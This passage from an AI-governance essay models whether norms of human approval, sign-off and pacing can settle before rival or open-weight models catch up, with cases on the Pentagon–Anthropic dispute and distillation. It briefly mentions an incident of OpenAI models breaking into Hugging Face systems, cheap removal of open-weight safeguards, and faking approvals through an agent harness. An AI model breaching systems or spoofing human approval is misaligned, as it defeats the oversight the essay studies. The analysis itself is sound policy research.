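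In cybersecurity, for example, open-weight models took five months to do the kind of work Claude Mythos Preview had pioneered, which is a fair estimate of how long defenders have to patch their systems. But five months would overestimate the window for an agreement among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI if Meta stayed outside and were only two months behind. Being late also matters less for defences, because software patched a month late is still safer from then on, whereas a late norm has to win over people who already have an alternative.

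### Calculating whether a norm is in time

Let W be the window and N the settling time. Let H be the head start, meaning the time by which work on the norm begins before the capability exists. The norm is in time if

N ≤ W + H.

If the window were six months and a norm took 18 months to settle, the companies would have to start setting it at least a year before the capability arrived.

Nobody knows W or N precisely, so a probability is more useful than a yes or no. The simplest assumption is that both times are exponentially distributed, like the waiting time until a radioactive atom decays. Without a head start, the norm then settles at a constant rate of 1/N per month and the window closes at a rate of 1/W, where N and W are now the mean times. The chance that the norm comes first is its share of the combined rate:

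P = (1/N) / (1/N + 1/W) = W / (W + N).

With a window (W) of 6 months, P is 75% if the norm takes 2 months to settle (N = 2) and 25% if it takes 18. Two months is roughly the time from the employees' letter to the accord, and 18 months is about how long AI companies took to adopt safety frameworks. So two people who agree completely about followers can reach opposite conclusions by timing different stages.

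A head start changes the formula to

P = 1 − (N / (W + N))·e^(−H/N).

The last factor is the chance that the norm is still unsettled when the capability arrives. If W = 6 and N = 18, a 12-month head start raises the chance of the norm settling before the window closes from 25% to 61%.

The exponential assumption gives a norm that hasn't yet settled the same chance of settling in its twentieth month as in its first. Real norms have to get through several stages, and followers need time to train and release a model, so very short times are rarer than the formula implies. Very long times are rarer too. The formula ignores both facts, so its result is too close to 50%. If the norm and the rival each had to complete four consecutive steps of equal average length, with their overall mean times unchanged, the slow norm's 25% chance of settling first would fall to 7%, and the fast norm's 75% chance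 would rise to 93%.

It also assumes the norm will settle eventually. If there is a 40% chance that the companies never agree, a result of 25% drops to 15%. And it treats the two times as independent, although one event can affect both. An accident like the Hugging Face incident might lead the companies to agree on a norm sooner and also lead a government to restrict open weights, which would lengthen the window. A strict norm might encourage a rival to advertise an agent without it, which would shorten the window.

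### The three norms

The inputs below are in months. Each set of three lists the value least favourable to the norm, then a middle estimate, then the most favourable value.

| | Approval norm | Sign-off norm | Pace norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window (W) | 2, 8, 16 | 5, 10, 14 | 3, 10, 15 |
| Settling time (N) | 36, 18, 6 | 36, 18, 6 | 60, 30, 6 |
| Head start (H) | 0, 0, 6 | 0, 6, 12 | 0, 0, 6 |
| Chance that the norm is in time | 5%, 31%, 90% | 12%, 54%, 96% | 5%, 25%, 89% |
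| Middle case with four equal steps | 14% | 45% | 7% |

The ranges are wide because one end combines three favourable values and the other combines three unfavourable ones, and either combination is unlikely to happen by chance. The middle values are more informative, but they are still judgements, and readers with better information can replace them.

The approval norm has the same windows as a new capability in long unsupervised projects. The window is two months if a company such as Meta stays out, eight months if the first alternative is an open-weight model, and 16 months for the slowest large companies. In the middle case, the norm has no head start because agents that send messages and spend money are already on sale. The exception is coding, where the window is zero until Anthropic changes Claude Code's default back.

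The sign-off norm has a somewhat longer window because the leaders' unreleased models add about three months to the middle lag of seven months for long tasks. This norm is also the most likely to get a head start, because models can't yet make some of the research decisions that it would reserve for people. The six-month figure for that head start is a guess, and it would be zero if AI development is already being automated, as one leading laboratory has said.

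For the pace norm, the comparison uses the catch-up time instead of the lag, because the leaders would be holding back. This norm has the longest middle settling time because it needs evaluators with access to several competing companies and probably a change in the law. Thirty months would be quick for ordinary legislation. The six-month case assumes that the US government imposes the norm, as it did with its restrictions on releases.

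To find out which input matters most, one can change each of them alone and leave the others at their middle values:

| Input changed | Approval norm | Sign-off norm | Pace norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 10–47% | 44–60% | 9–33% |
| Settling time | 18–57% | 34–86% | 14–63% |
| Head start | 31–50% | 36–67% | 25–39% |

For the approval norm, the chance of settling before the window closes depends most on how long the norm takes to settle, but the length of the window matters almost as much. The low end of the window depends almost entirely on which closed developers take part. If Meta joined, the window would grow from two months to eight, and the chance would rise from 10% to 31%. Persuading one more company may be easier than getting the whole group to settle a norm a year sooner.

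The estimate for the sign-off norm depends far more on the settling time than on the window, so measuring the followers' lag more precisely would improve it little. Finding out how soon auditors can check who approved a training run would be more useful. The companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of December and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January. If those standards included a rule on human sign-off, the settling time could be much closer to six months than to 18.

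The settling time matters most for the pace norm too, and there it depends mainly on governments. The middle estimate of 25% may be too pessimistic, however, because it assumes that the leaders hold back the whole time the norm is settling. If they carry on as usual until it settles, followers don't start catching up until the first pause, and the catch-up time should be compared with a single 90-day wait. Open-weight developers would need about seven to 15 months to catch up, so they would still be behind when the wait ended. A closed rival two months behind might need only three months, so it could catch up during a single wait.

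## Judging whether a norm survives once outsiders can ignore it

The argument for a limited window assumes that an agreement established before rivals arrive will last once they do. Since about 1950, economists have studied a closely related problem, in which a few firms limit their output while a fringe of other firms selling to the same customers does not.

### Why a group can hold while outsiders profit

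*On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) provides the standard model. In it, k of n identical firms selling the same product form a cartel that produces less to raise the price. The other firms, called the fringe, take that price as given and expand output until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. Fringe firms always earn more than cartel members because they sell more at the same high price.

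One might expect members to leave until no cartel remains. But when a firm leaves, the price falls, and the firm that left has to live with the lower price too. Let πd(k) be a member's profit when the cartel has k members, and πc(k) an outsider's. The cartel is stable if two conditions hold:

πc(k − 1) ≤ πd(k), so no member gains by leaving;

πd(k + 1) ≤ πc(k), so no outsider gains by joining.

d’Aspremont and colleagues prove that a finite industry always has a stable cartel. One can find it by starting with a single firm and adding others for as long as the next one gains by joining. If the industry instead consists of countless tiny firms, no single departure affects the price, so every member has a reason to leave.

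In their example with simple demand and cost curves, the stable cartel has exactly three members in any industry of four or more firms. The cartel raises the price less when more firms stay outside. By their formulas, it raises the price 16% above the competitive level in an industry of four firms and 2% in an industry of ten.

### The same model with restraint in place of price

Suppose, using invented numbers, that four leading companies each earn 100 when none of them keeps the approval norm. Each company that adopts the strict version raises all four companies' earnings by 10 each, because agents cause fewer accidents and more customers trust them. The adopter also loses 4 in business to the companies without the norm, which split it equally.

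| Companies keeping the norm | Each of them earns | Each of the others earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 |
| 1 | 106 | 111.3 |
| 2 | 116 | 124 |
| 3 | 126 | 142 |
| 4 | 140 | – |

Three of the four companies keep the norm. If one of them left, its earnings would fall from 126 to 124, and if the fourth joined, its earnings would fall from 142 to 140. The fourth company earns the most, but none of the other three would gain by leaving.

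The result depends on how much a company benefits from its own restraint. A company that leaves the group of three stops losing 4 and gains another 4 from the remaining members, but loses the 10 that its own restraint was adding. If that benefit were 7 instead of 10, only two companies would keep the norm, and if it were below 4, none would.

### How much business the fringe can take

In the original cartel model, outsiders can't serve everyone because each additional unit costs them more than the last. If they could expand without limit at a constant cost, no cartel could hold the price up. For open-weight models, the limit is the number of chips available to hosting firms.

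Suppose these firms can take on K more in business from customers who dislike the norm, and they take it equally from the companies that keep the norm. Three companies will keep it as long as 126 − K/3 is at least 124, so K can be at most 6. Two will keep it as long as 116 − K/2 is at least 111.3, so K can be at most about 9.3.

| Room at hosting firms (K) | If the norm is already in force | If it has to start with one company |
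|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 | Three companies keep it | It spreads to three companies |
| 6 to 9.3 | Two companies keep it | Nobody starts |
| Above 9.3 | It collapses | Nobody starts |

The middle row makes the strongest case for setting the norm early. At K = 8, two companies that already keep the norm earn 112 each, and either would earn slightly less by dropping it. A company that adopted the norm alone would earn only 98, less than the 100 it earns without it. An established norm can therefore survive a fringe that would have deterred a company from adopting it alone. Two companies that adopted it together would also earn 112 each, so an agreement might still establish the norm even if one company's example would not.

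The hosting firm Fireworks already handles enough volume to serve about 24 million heavy users. Most of that capacity is taken, but it indicates roughly how much hosts can build. Long unsupervised work uses up capacity much faster. One attempt at the British testers' 20-hour cyber operation could use as many tokens as a heavy user needs for two months. A chip shortage should therefore protect a norm on overnight projects better than one on errands. DeepSeek's large price rise in August is consistent with a shortage, although companies also raise prices for other reasons. This protection is temporary because hosts can buy more chips.

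### Where the analogy fails

The cartel model assumes that firms and their products are identical. Frontier AI models differ, and many customers pay more for the better one. Posada studies a version of the cartel model with differentiated products and finds that the fringe does not necessarily free ride. That should make an AI norm more likely to survive than the simple model implies, at least for work where customers notice the leaders' advantage.

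Other differences make an approval norm more fragile than a cartel. Cartel members see the high price every day, whereas companies that keep the norm benefit from avoiding accidents, and that benefit is easy to doubt when setting budgets. The model also has a fixed number of firms, while AI followers keep arriving and improving. d'Aspremont and colleagues acknowledge that their model is static and allows only full membership or none, but an AI company can endorse a norm and still weaken it through a default setting.

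The stability conditions also assume that when one firm joins or leaves, no other firm follows. A group that passes both tests can still unravel if one company's departure leads a second to leave. But a breakdown may still leave something behind. In *Quasi-monopolies*, d'Aspremont and Gabszewicz study what remains of a cartel after some members undercut its price, and argue that a new market structure may emerge. Similarly, an approval norm might shrink to a rule about payments.

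### Leaving the group and entering from outside

A norm can stop being effective because a follower catches up or because a member abandons it. Catching up takes months, but a member can abandon the norm in an afternoon, and the capability lag doesn't measure that risk.

An estimate can include both risks by adding a term to the formula for the chance that a norm settles before the window closes. With N and W again as the mean settling time and window, and a chance λ per month that each of m members leaves,

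P = (1/N) / (1/N + 1/W + mλ).

This assumes that a single departure ends the norm. For the approval norm, the middle values of N = 18 and W = 8 gave 31%. If each of three members has a 20% chance per year of leaving (λ ≈ 0.019), the result falls to 24%. With that risk of departure, it would be only 50% even if no outsider ever arrived. The 20% is a placeholder, but even a modest risk of defection substantially lowers the result when a norm takes a year and a half to settle.

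A larger group has fewer companies outside it but more members that could leave. Which effect is larger depends on whether the norm can survive one departure, as it can in the example with four companies.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest test so far began when the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on the use of its Claude models. The department had started using Claude in 2024, under contracts that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use", and on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

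Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that even fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but he objected that today's models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person. He offered to work with the department on making them more reliable. He also wrote that officials had threatened to label Anthropic a security risk and to use emergency powers to force it to remove the limits, and pointed out that the two threats contradict each other.

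A rival, OpenAI, took the work almost at once. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026) is time-stamped 10:12 p.m. in Washington on 27 February, the day of the deadline. OpenAI had no earlier contract for classified work. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) lists eight companies that had agreements with the Pentagon by 1 May: SpaceX (now including xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Reflection, a startup that makes open models, is the closest to a fringe developer on that list. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported that small defence startups were getting calls from generals and investors. But the first replacement was one of Anthropic's closest competitors, so how far followers lagged made no difference.

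Moving the work took longer. On 6 March the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on 10 September that about 90% of classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Work on Maven, the military's targeting and intelligence system, had moved months earlier. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT models better than Claude, but he had led the break with Anthropic and so had a reason to say so. Six months is within the three to nine months that a large company might need to adopt open models for the first time, although the department was switching between closed models and had a deadline.

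It is less clear whether the limits themselves survived. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI names the same two limits as Anthropic and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It says it runs its own safety software, keeps staff with security clearances involved and supplies models only through the cloud, whereas fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself. It also asked the government to offer every laboratory the same terms.

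The contract is weaker than this summary suggests. It allows "all lawful purposes" and bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The policy it cites, a 2023 directive, does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the contract refers to today's rules, so loosening them later would not loosen the limit. The restriction to the cloud is an obstacle for a drone that has to work without a data link, but less of one for a system that picks targets on a server and sends them to weapons. Anthropic's contract required a person to make the decision to attack, regardless of department policy, while OpenAI's mostly lets the department decide when a person must be involved.

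Other companies seem to have asked for less, or at least disclosed less. Google's agreement permits "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters report carried in Hiru News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*. Senator Warren's office complained in July that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about safeguards in any of the contracts.

### How the dispute stands now

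Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had labelled it a supply-chain risk under two laws. A federal judge in California set aside one label on 27 August 2026. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, and that label remains in force.

The government's case rested partly on Anthropic's control over its model. Bot Mutiny reports that Michael cited the company's ability to change the model's guardrails, and an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic answered that this was a misunderstanding and that it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. The majority held that good intentions were irrelevant, since the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Henderson dissented, warning that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to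 accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

AFPI, the policy institute that filed the only outside brief for the government in that court, objects to a supplier having a "private veto" over lawful operations. It argues that officials who answer to the public should set the terms of war. That argument has force in a democracy, and it also applies to norms that a few companies agree on among themselves. But it doesn't address what should happen when the law has not caught up, which was Amodei's point about surveillance.

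On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the ruling would let the Pentagon punish any contractor that fell out of favour. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Anthropic and the Pentagon were still at an impasse. On 20 November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

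Anthropic's refusal has cost it money. In March it gave the court evidence that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic was asking for emergency relief, so it had reason to emphasise its losses. Its other revenue was also growing fast enough for it to afford losing this customer. A smaller company, or one that depended on the military, might have given in. The dispute shows that a leading company will sometimes keep a norm even when doing so is expensive, and that its refusal doesn't stop the customer from getting the same capability elsewhere.

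### Safety commitments that depend on rivals

Anthropic gave up a different commitment in the same week. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it introduced in 2023, committed the company to holding back more capable models if the required safeguards weren't ready. The third version, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause on its own and separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's stated reason was that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others with weaker safeguards went ahead.

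OpenAI had reserved a similar freedom in April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

Both companies have a point. A safeguard does less good if anyone can get the same dangerous capability elsewhere, so the benefit of one company's restraint falls as others abandon theirs. In the four-company example, the 10 would become a smaller number. But each company judges for itself when its rivals have become careless enough, and it gains commercially from concluding that they have.

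The two policies also respond to rivals at different times. OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival releases a system, so such a norm could last at least until a follower arrived. An open-weight release could meet that condition, and if the average lag holds, it would come about five months after the leaders reached the capability. Anthropic changed its policy because of what rivals could be expected to do during a pause, and that kind of reasoning can end a commitment before anyone has broken it.

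Within a few days, Anthropic held to its limits on military use but gave up its promise to pause development even if its competitors didn't. One explanation is that Anthropic lost one customer by refusing the Pentagon, but could have lost its place at the frontier by stopping development. This is one company in one week, but it suggests that the pace norm will be harder to sustain than the approval norm, because a company that follows the pace norm alone risks falling behind its competitors as well as losing sales.

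### Whether good practice spreads from the leader

Amodei has long argued that competition can also improve safety, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top". Hiring is his main example, but in his November essay he says customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. He compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it works without anyone coordinating. He thinks it still works, though less strongly, for a company that isn't in the lead.

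Several cases fit this pattern. Anthropic's main rivals followed it in adopting safety frameworks, although some had also promised governments that they would write one, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators close access. During the Pentagon dispute, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. OpenAI also told the government that it opposed the security-risk label. A company whose employees support Anthropic has a reason to claim limits as strict as Anthropic's.

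OpenAI nevertheless signed a contract with looser wording on the day of Anthropic's deadline. Anthropic's example influenced what OpenAI promised in public more clearly than what it gave up. With coding agents, however, Anthropic itself reduced human control by moving its users from human approval to an automated check, and competitors could copy that change too.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the hiring mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the companies they turned down about how much the practice matters. His larger objection is that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to build superintelligence. He considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the improvement is worth the extra speed. He adds that a company in second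 place can also have this effect, so it is a poor reason to insist on being first.

The evidence supports a narrower version of Amodei's claim, that practices spread quickly when recruits can see them and they cost few sales. Researchers care who decides what their own laboratory trains, so hiring could help the sign-off norm. It is less likely to help the norm that shopping agents ask before they pay, because few people choose an employer for that reason.

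### Anthropic's training delay

The latest example is too recent to have had much influence. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training its next model, by at least six weeks, to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues.

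Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of six weeks. One would expect a small effect from a delay that covers one company and leaves its smaller experiments running. In an earlier post, the AI Futures Project defined pacing as moderating when AI above a given level of capability is developed anywhere in a country, or internationally. By that definition, a pause by one company achieves little if a competitor reaches that level at about the same time.

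As in the four-company example, a lone pause adds almost nothing to the shared benefit, so it lasts only while the company loses little by it or has reasons besides profit. The delay would matter much more if it led OpenAI, Google or Meta to do the same. Whether any of them does so in the next few months will be a good test of the Race to the Top, because they would lose time at the frontier.

### What keeps a norm in force after rivals arrive

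Some institutions can sustain a norm by making alternatives harder to use. They differ in whether they restrain members, outsiders or both.

**Law** restrains both leading developers and their customers when it applies to whoever uses an agent. A law that applies only to leading developers keeps them from abandoning a norm but leaves customers free to go elsewhere. The US government's restrictions on releases have the same weakness. The Center for American Progress reports that the government considered acting against Chinese open-weight models too, but American technology companies objected and it has not done so. Existing law can also punish accidents without a rule on agents. State attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI after its models broke into systems at Hugging Face.

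Procurement can be just as powerful, because a large buyer can require approval steps of every supplier. The Pentagon used this power in the opposite direction, and its influence reaches beyond its own contracts. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A cautious contractor might stop using them even for work unrelated to defence. If the ruling stands, a norm that a big government customer dislikes will be hard to maintain by contract alone.

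Insurance has helped to entrench a safety scheme before. The American nuclear utilities' mutual insurer considers inspection ratings from the operators' institute when it sets premiums, so a badly run plant pays more. An insurer could likewise charge more to cover AI agents that send money without human approval, though it would need claims data to decide how much more. If the data showed that automated checks prevented losses better than human approval, insurance would strengthen oversight in general but weaken the norm that a person must approve.

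**Technical standards** work best where everyone has to connect to the same system. Card networks could therefore enforce human approval for purchases, much as they already make every shop that accepts cards meet their security standard. Deleting files and sending emails don't depend on a shared system in this way, and anyone can run their own mail server.

**Reputation** mostly restrains companies that have one to lose. Meta or Amazon would suffer if its agent emptied a customer's bank account, as would a follower trying to win business from banks, but an anonymous developer who publishes a modified model would not. Reputation also works only when people can see breaches, so for now it can do little to support the sign-off norm.

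## Choosing measures that lengthen the window

Laws, purchasing rules and insurance can hold a norm in place after rivals arrive. Governments and leading developers can also try to delay those rivals. A measure meant to do so has to slow a follower's own research, reduce what it learns from the leaders, or lengthen the time between a model's release and the launch of a service that customers can use.

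Most proposals target Chinese companies, which limits how much the proposals can lengthen the window. If every Chinese open model disappeared, the best remaining one would be Amazon's Ergo. On 3 December, Ergo's lag on the Progress Index was 84 days longer than Kimi K3.1 Pro's, so measures against Chinese models alone could have added at most about three months to the open-weight lag that day. These measures also don't address closed American rivals such as Meta.

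### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that some officials wanted to revive plans to restrict Chinese open models. The administration had considered several in 2025. One would have put Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, in effect cutting off American access without a licence. Another would have had security agencies publish a warning about the laboratories. A third, an executive order, would have let American firms host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Commerce had also drafted supply-chain rules. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation had blocked all of these plans. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, now wrote that the leading closed laboratories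 wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors.

Within days the administration was talking mostly about theft. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable, but defended open models and legitimate distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Moonshot denied the accusation. Just Security called it technically weak and quoted Nathan Lambert, who thought Fable 5 had probably come out too late for Moonshot to distill it into K3.

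Businesses that used or hosted open models objected quickly. In a letter to the administration, 179 start-ups argued that losing access to foreign models would stifle competition and entrench incumbents (quoted in TechCentral.ie's *US v China*). The industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), appeared on 24 July and had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. It acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but it opposes prohibition and calls for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for unlawful copying. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first, but did so over the weekend (Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*).

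Anthropic did not sign. In a statement released on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He argued that barring American businesses from using such models would protect AI companies from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the same day, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

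The government then decided not to act, at least for the time being. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times report that senior officials had discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with Chinese developers of open models. After the outcry, they turned to making American models more competitive. The Times also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Amodei's statement doesn't quite contradict this, since a company can oppose a ban and still want narrower restrictions.

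In early August the White House had also left open models out of its framework for testing new models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) called the policy on Chinese models "far from resolved", which is still fair. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the government had not put any developer of Chinese open models on the Entity List over distillation. But in November officials were discussing whether to make American firms disclose their use of Chinese models (The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*).

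### Chip controls and action against distillation

Gan's model allows rough estimates of the effects of Amodei's first two proposals. Chip controls mainly slow a follower's own research, and action against distillation reduces diffusion. The table starts from today's five-month lag and shows how many months the lag and the catch-up time would eventually reach. The two figures in each cell assume that diffusion initially supplies 80% and 50% of the follower's progress, respectively.

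| Change | Lag (80% / 50%) | Catch-up time if leaders halt (80% / 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 / 5.0 | 10 / 7 |
| Own research at half speed | 5.6 / 7.5 | 14 / 14 |
| Diffusion cut by a quarter | 6.7 / 6.7 | 13 / 9 |
| Both | 7.5 / 10.0 | 19 / 18 |

Chip controls therefore add only about one to three months to the lag, even if they halve the speed of a follower's research. They add more to the catch-up time, which depends more on the follower's own research.

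There is room to tighten the chip export controls. Anthropic cites prosecutors' charges over the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. American export law covers sales of chips but not remote access to them. In January the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close that gap, but the Senate had not passed it when Anthropic's paper came out in May. Also in January, the Commerce Department loosened the controls by agreeing to consider some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case. Licensed chips were still not reaching China in September, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

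Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would require much larger cuts. In the 80% case, a 12-month lead would require cutting diffusion and the followers' own research by slightly more than half each. A 24-month lead would require halving their research and cutting diffusion by more than three quarters. The 12-month lead is ambitious, and the 24-month lead would require closing nearly every channel of diffusion, including published papers and engineers who change jobs.

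Chip makers lose sales under tighter controls. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that other critics argue the controls mainly help China's chip industry grow. Anthropic replies that China was subsidising that industry long before the controls, and cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. That is a good answer for the next two years, which is about as long as it takes to set a norm, but a weaker one for the 2030s.

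The table's cut of a quarter assumes that distillation accounts for half of all diffusion and that enforcement stops half of that distillation. Both figures are guesses. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) describes distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and reports that it significantly shortens development. If this is right, distillation's share may be larger than half.

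Extraction campaigns are hard to stop. The agencies describe requests that go through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations", and automatically switch routes when a provider blocks one. Anthropic has responded by preventing users from editing the conversation history they send back to its models, which makes the models' reasoning harder to extract. It also wants Congress to make such campaigns clearly illegal and to help laboratories share information about them. Honest customers get less flexible products as a result, and probably face more identity checks. Even so, this measure has the fewest opponents in the United States, since the industry letter also accepts action against unlawful extraction.

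### Staged access and mandatory testing

Developers can give a new model to selected users first. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview and OpenAI with its cybersecurity model. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the White House had begun choosing the recipients itself, although an official denied that it approves private companies' releases.

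On 12 June, in an earlier and cruder restriction, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, says the interruption lasted two weeks and reports the concern that such restrictions could help Chinese developers. Customers who suddenly lose access to a closed model have a reason to try an open-weight model, which nobody can switch off.

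If followers can copy only from models on sale, holding each new model back for three months adds three months to the leaders' internal lead, which helps the sign-off norm. The delay doesn't lengthen the lag between the leaders' products and the followers', so it helps the approval norm only if the leaders use the time to decide what the new agent must get approval for.

Testing works differently because it can apply to followers too. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering whether to include open models in the voluntary White House framework. If leaders wait 90 days for tests and open developers don't, open models come up to three months closer to the products on sale. Testing everyone prevents this, so it can preserve up to three months of the window but can't extend it further. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a stricter version,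 in which developers publish the weights of advanced models only with credible evidence that the risks can be managed. It notes that one company can release a model openly with hardly any evaluation even when another considers such a model too dangerous to release that way.

Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might take part because it also has reason to fear biological weapons. In late September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but that is much less than a shared testing regime. The main domestic objection is that the rules could be so burdensome that only closed developers could comply. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that such rules would hand leadership in open models to other countries.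 Exempting less capable models, as Amodei proposes, protects start-ups and universities but not a company that publishes the weights of near-frontier models.

Neither kind of testing would help the approval norm much unless the tests checked whether agents follow it. The tests Amodei describes cover cyber, biological and alignment risks, so an agent could pass all of them and still email strangers without asking for approval.

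### Hosting duties, durable safeguards and bans

Duties on hosting firms lengthen the time between a model's release and a usable service. If hosts had to guarantee a model's security and accept liability, as the abandoned executive order proposed, they would probably review each model before offering it, and some would drop Chinese models. For a large American company that uses American hosts, a reasonable guess for the delay is one to three months. An individual could use a foreign host or Moonshot itself on the day of release. Start-ups would bear much of the burden, because they rely on cheap hosted models and can't easily run large ones themselves.

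Hosts are also only part of the supply. A joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that Chinese open models are widely used in the American economy but hard to track, since anyone can download one, rename it and build it into another product. A disclosure rule would give people who estimate the window a record they now lack of which companies have switched and for what work, though it would not delay anybody by much.

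Some researchers are trying to make safeguards in open weights harder to remove. The House committees estimate that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model costs a few thousand dollars of computing. Özcan and colleagues note that users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident when they adapt it. Amodei calls recent work by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training promising, but gives no measure of how well it resists tampering.

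Even a safeguard that nobody could remove would do little for the approval norm. A developer could train an open model never to send a payment without approval, but the approval reaches the model through the harness, and whoever runs the harness can insert a false one. The safeguard would therefore add roughly zero months to the window against a determined user, though it would add more among people who never change the defaults, provided that followers choose to build it in.

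Bans have the most visible drawbacks. Tom's Hardware pointed out in July that downloadable weights could make an American ban nearly impossible to enforce. Large companies would mostly obey one and have to use Ergo or something like it instead of Kimi, which accounts for the three months. Individuals, and companies outside the United States, would lose nothing. A ban on all open weights would reach further, but customers who wanted an agent without approval steps could still buy one from a closed developer that rejected the norm.

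China may impose the most effective restriction itself. The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced models. That would keep the new weights off the internet, which no American ban can do.

### Who a restriction delays

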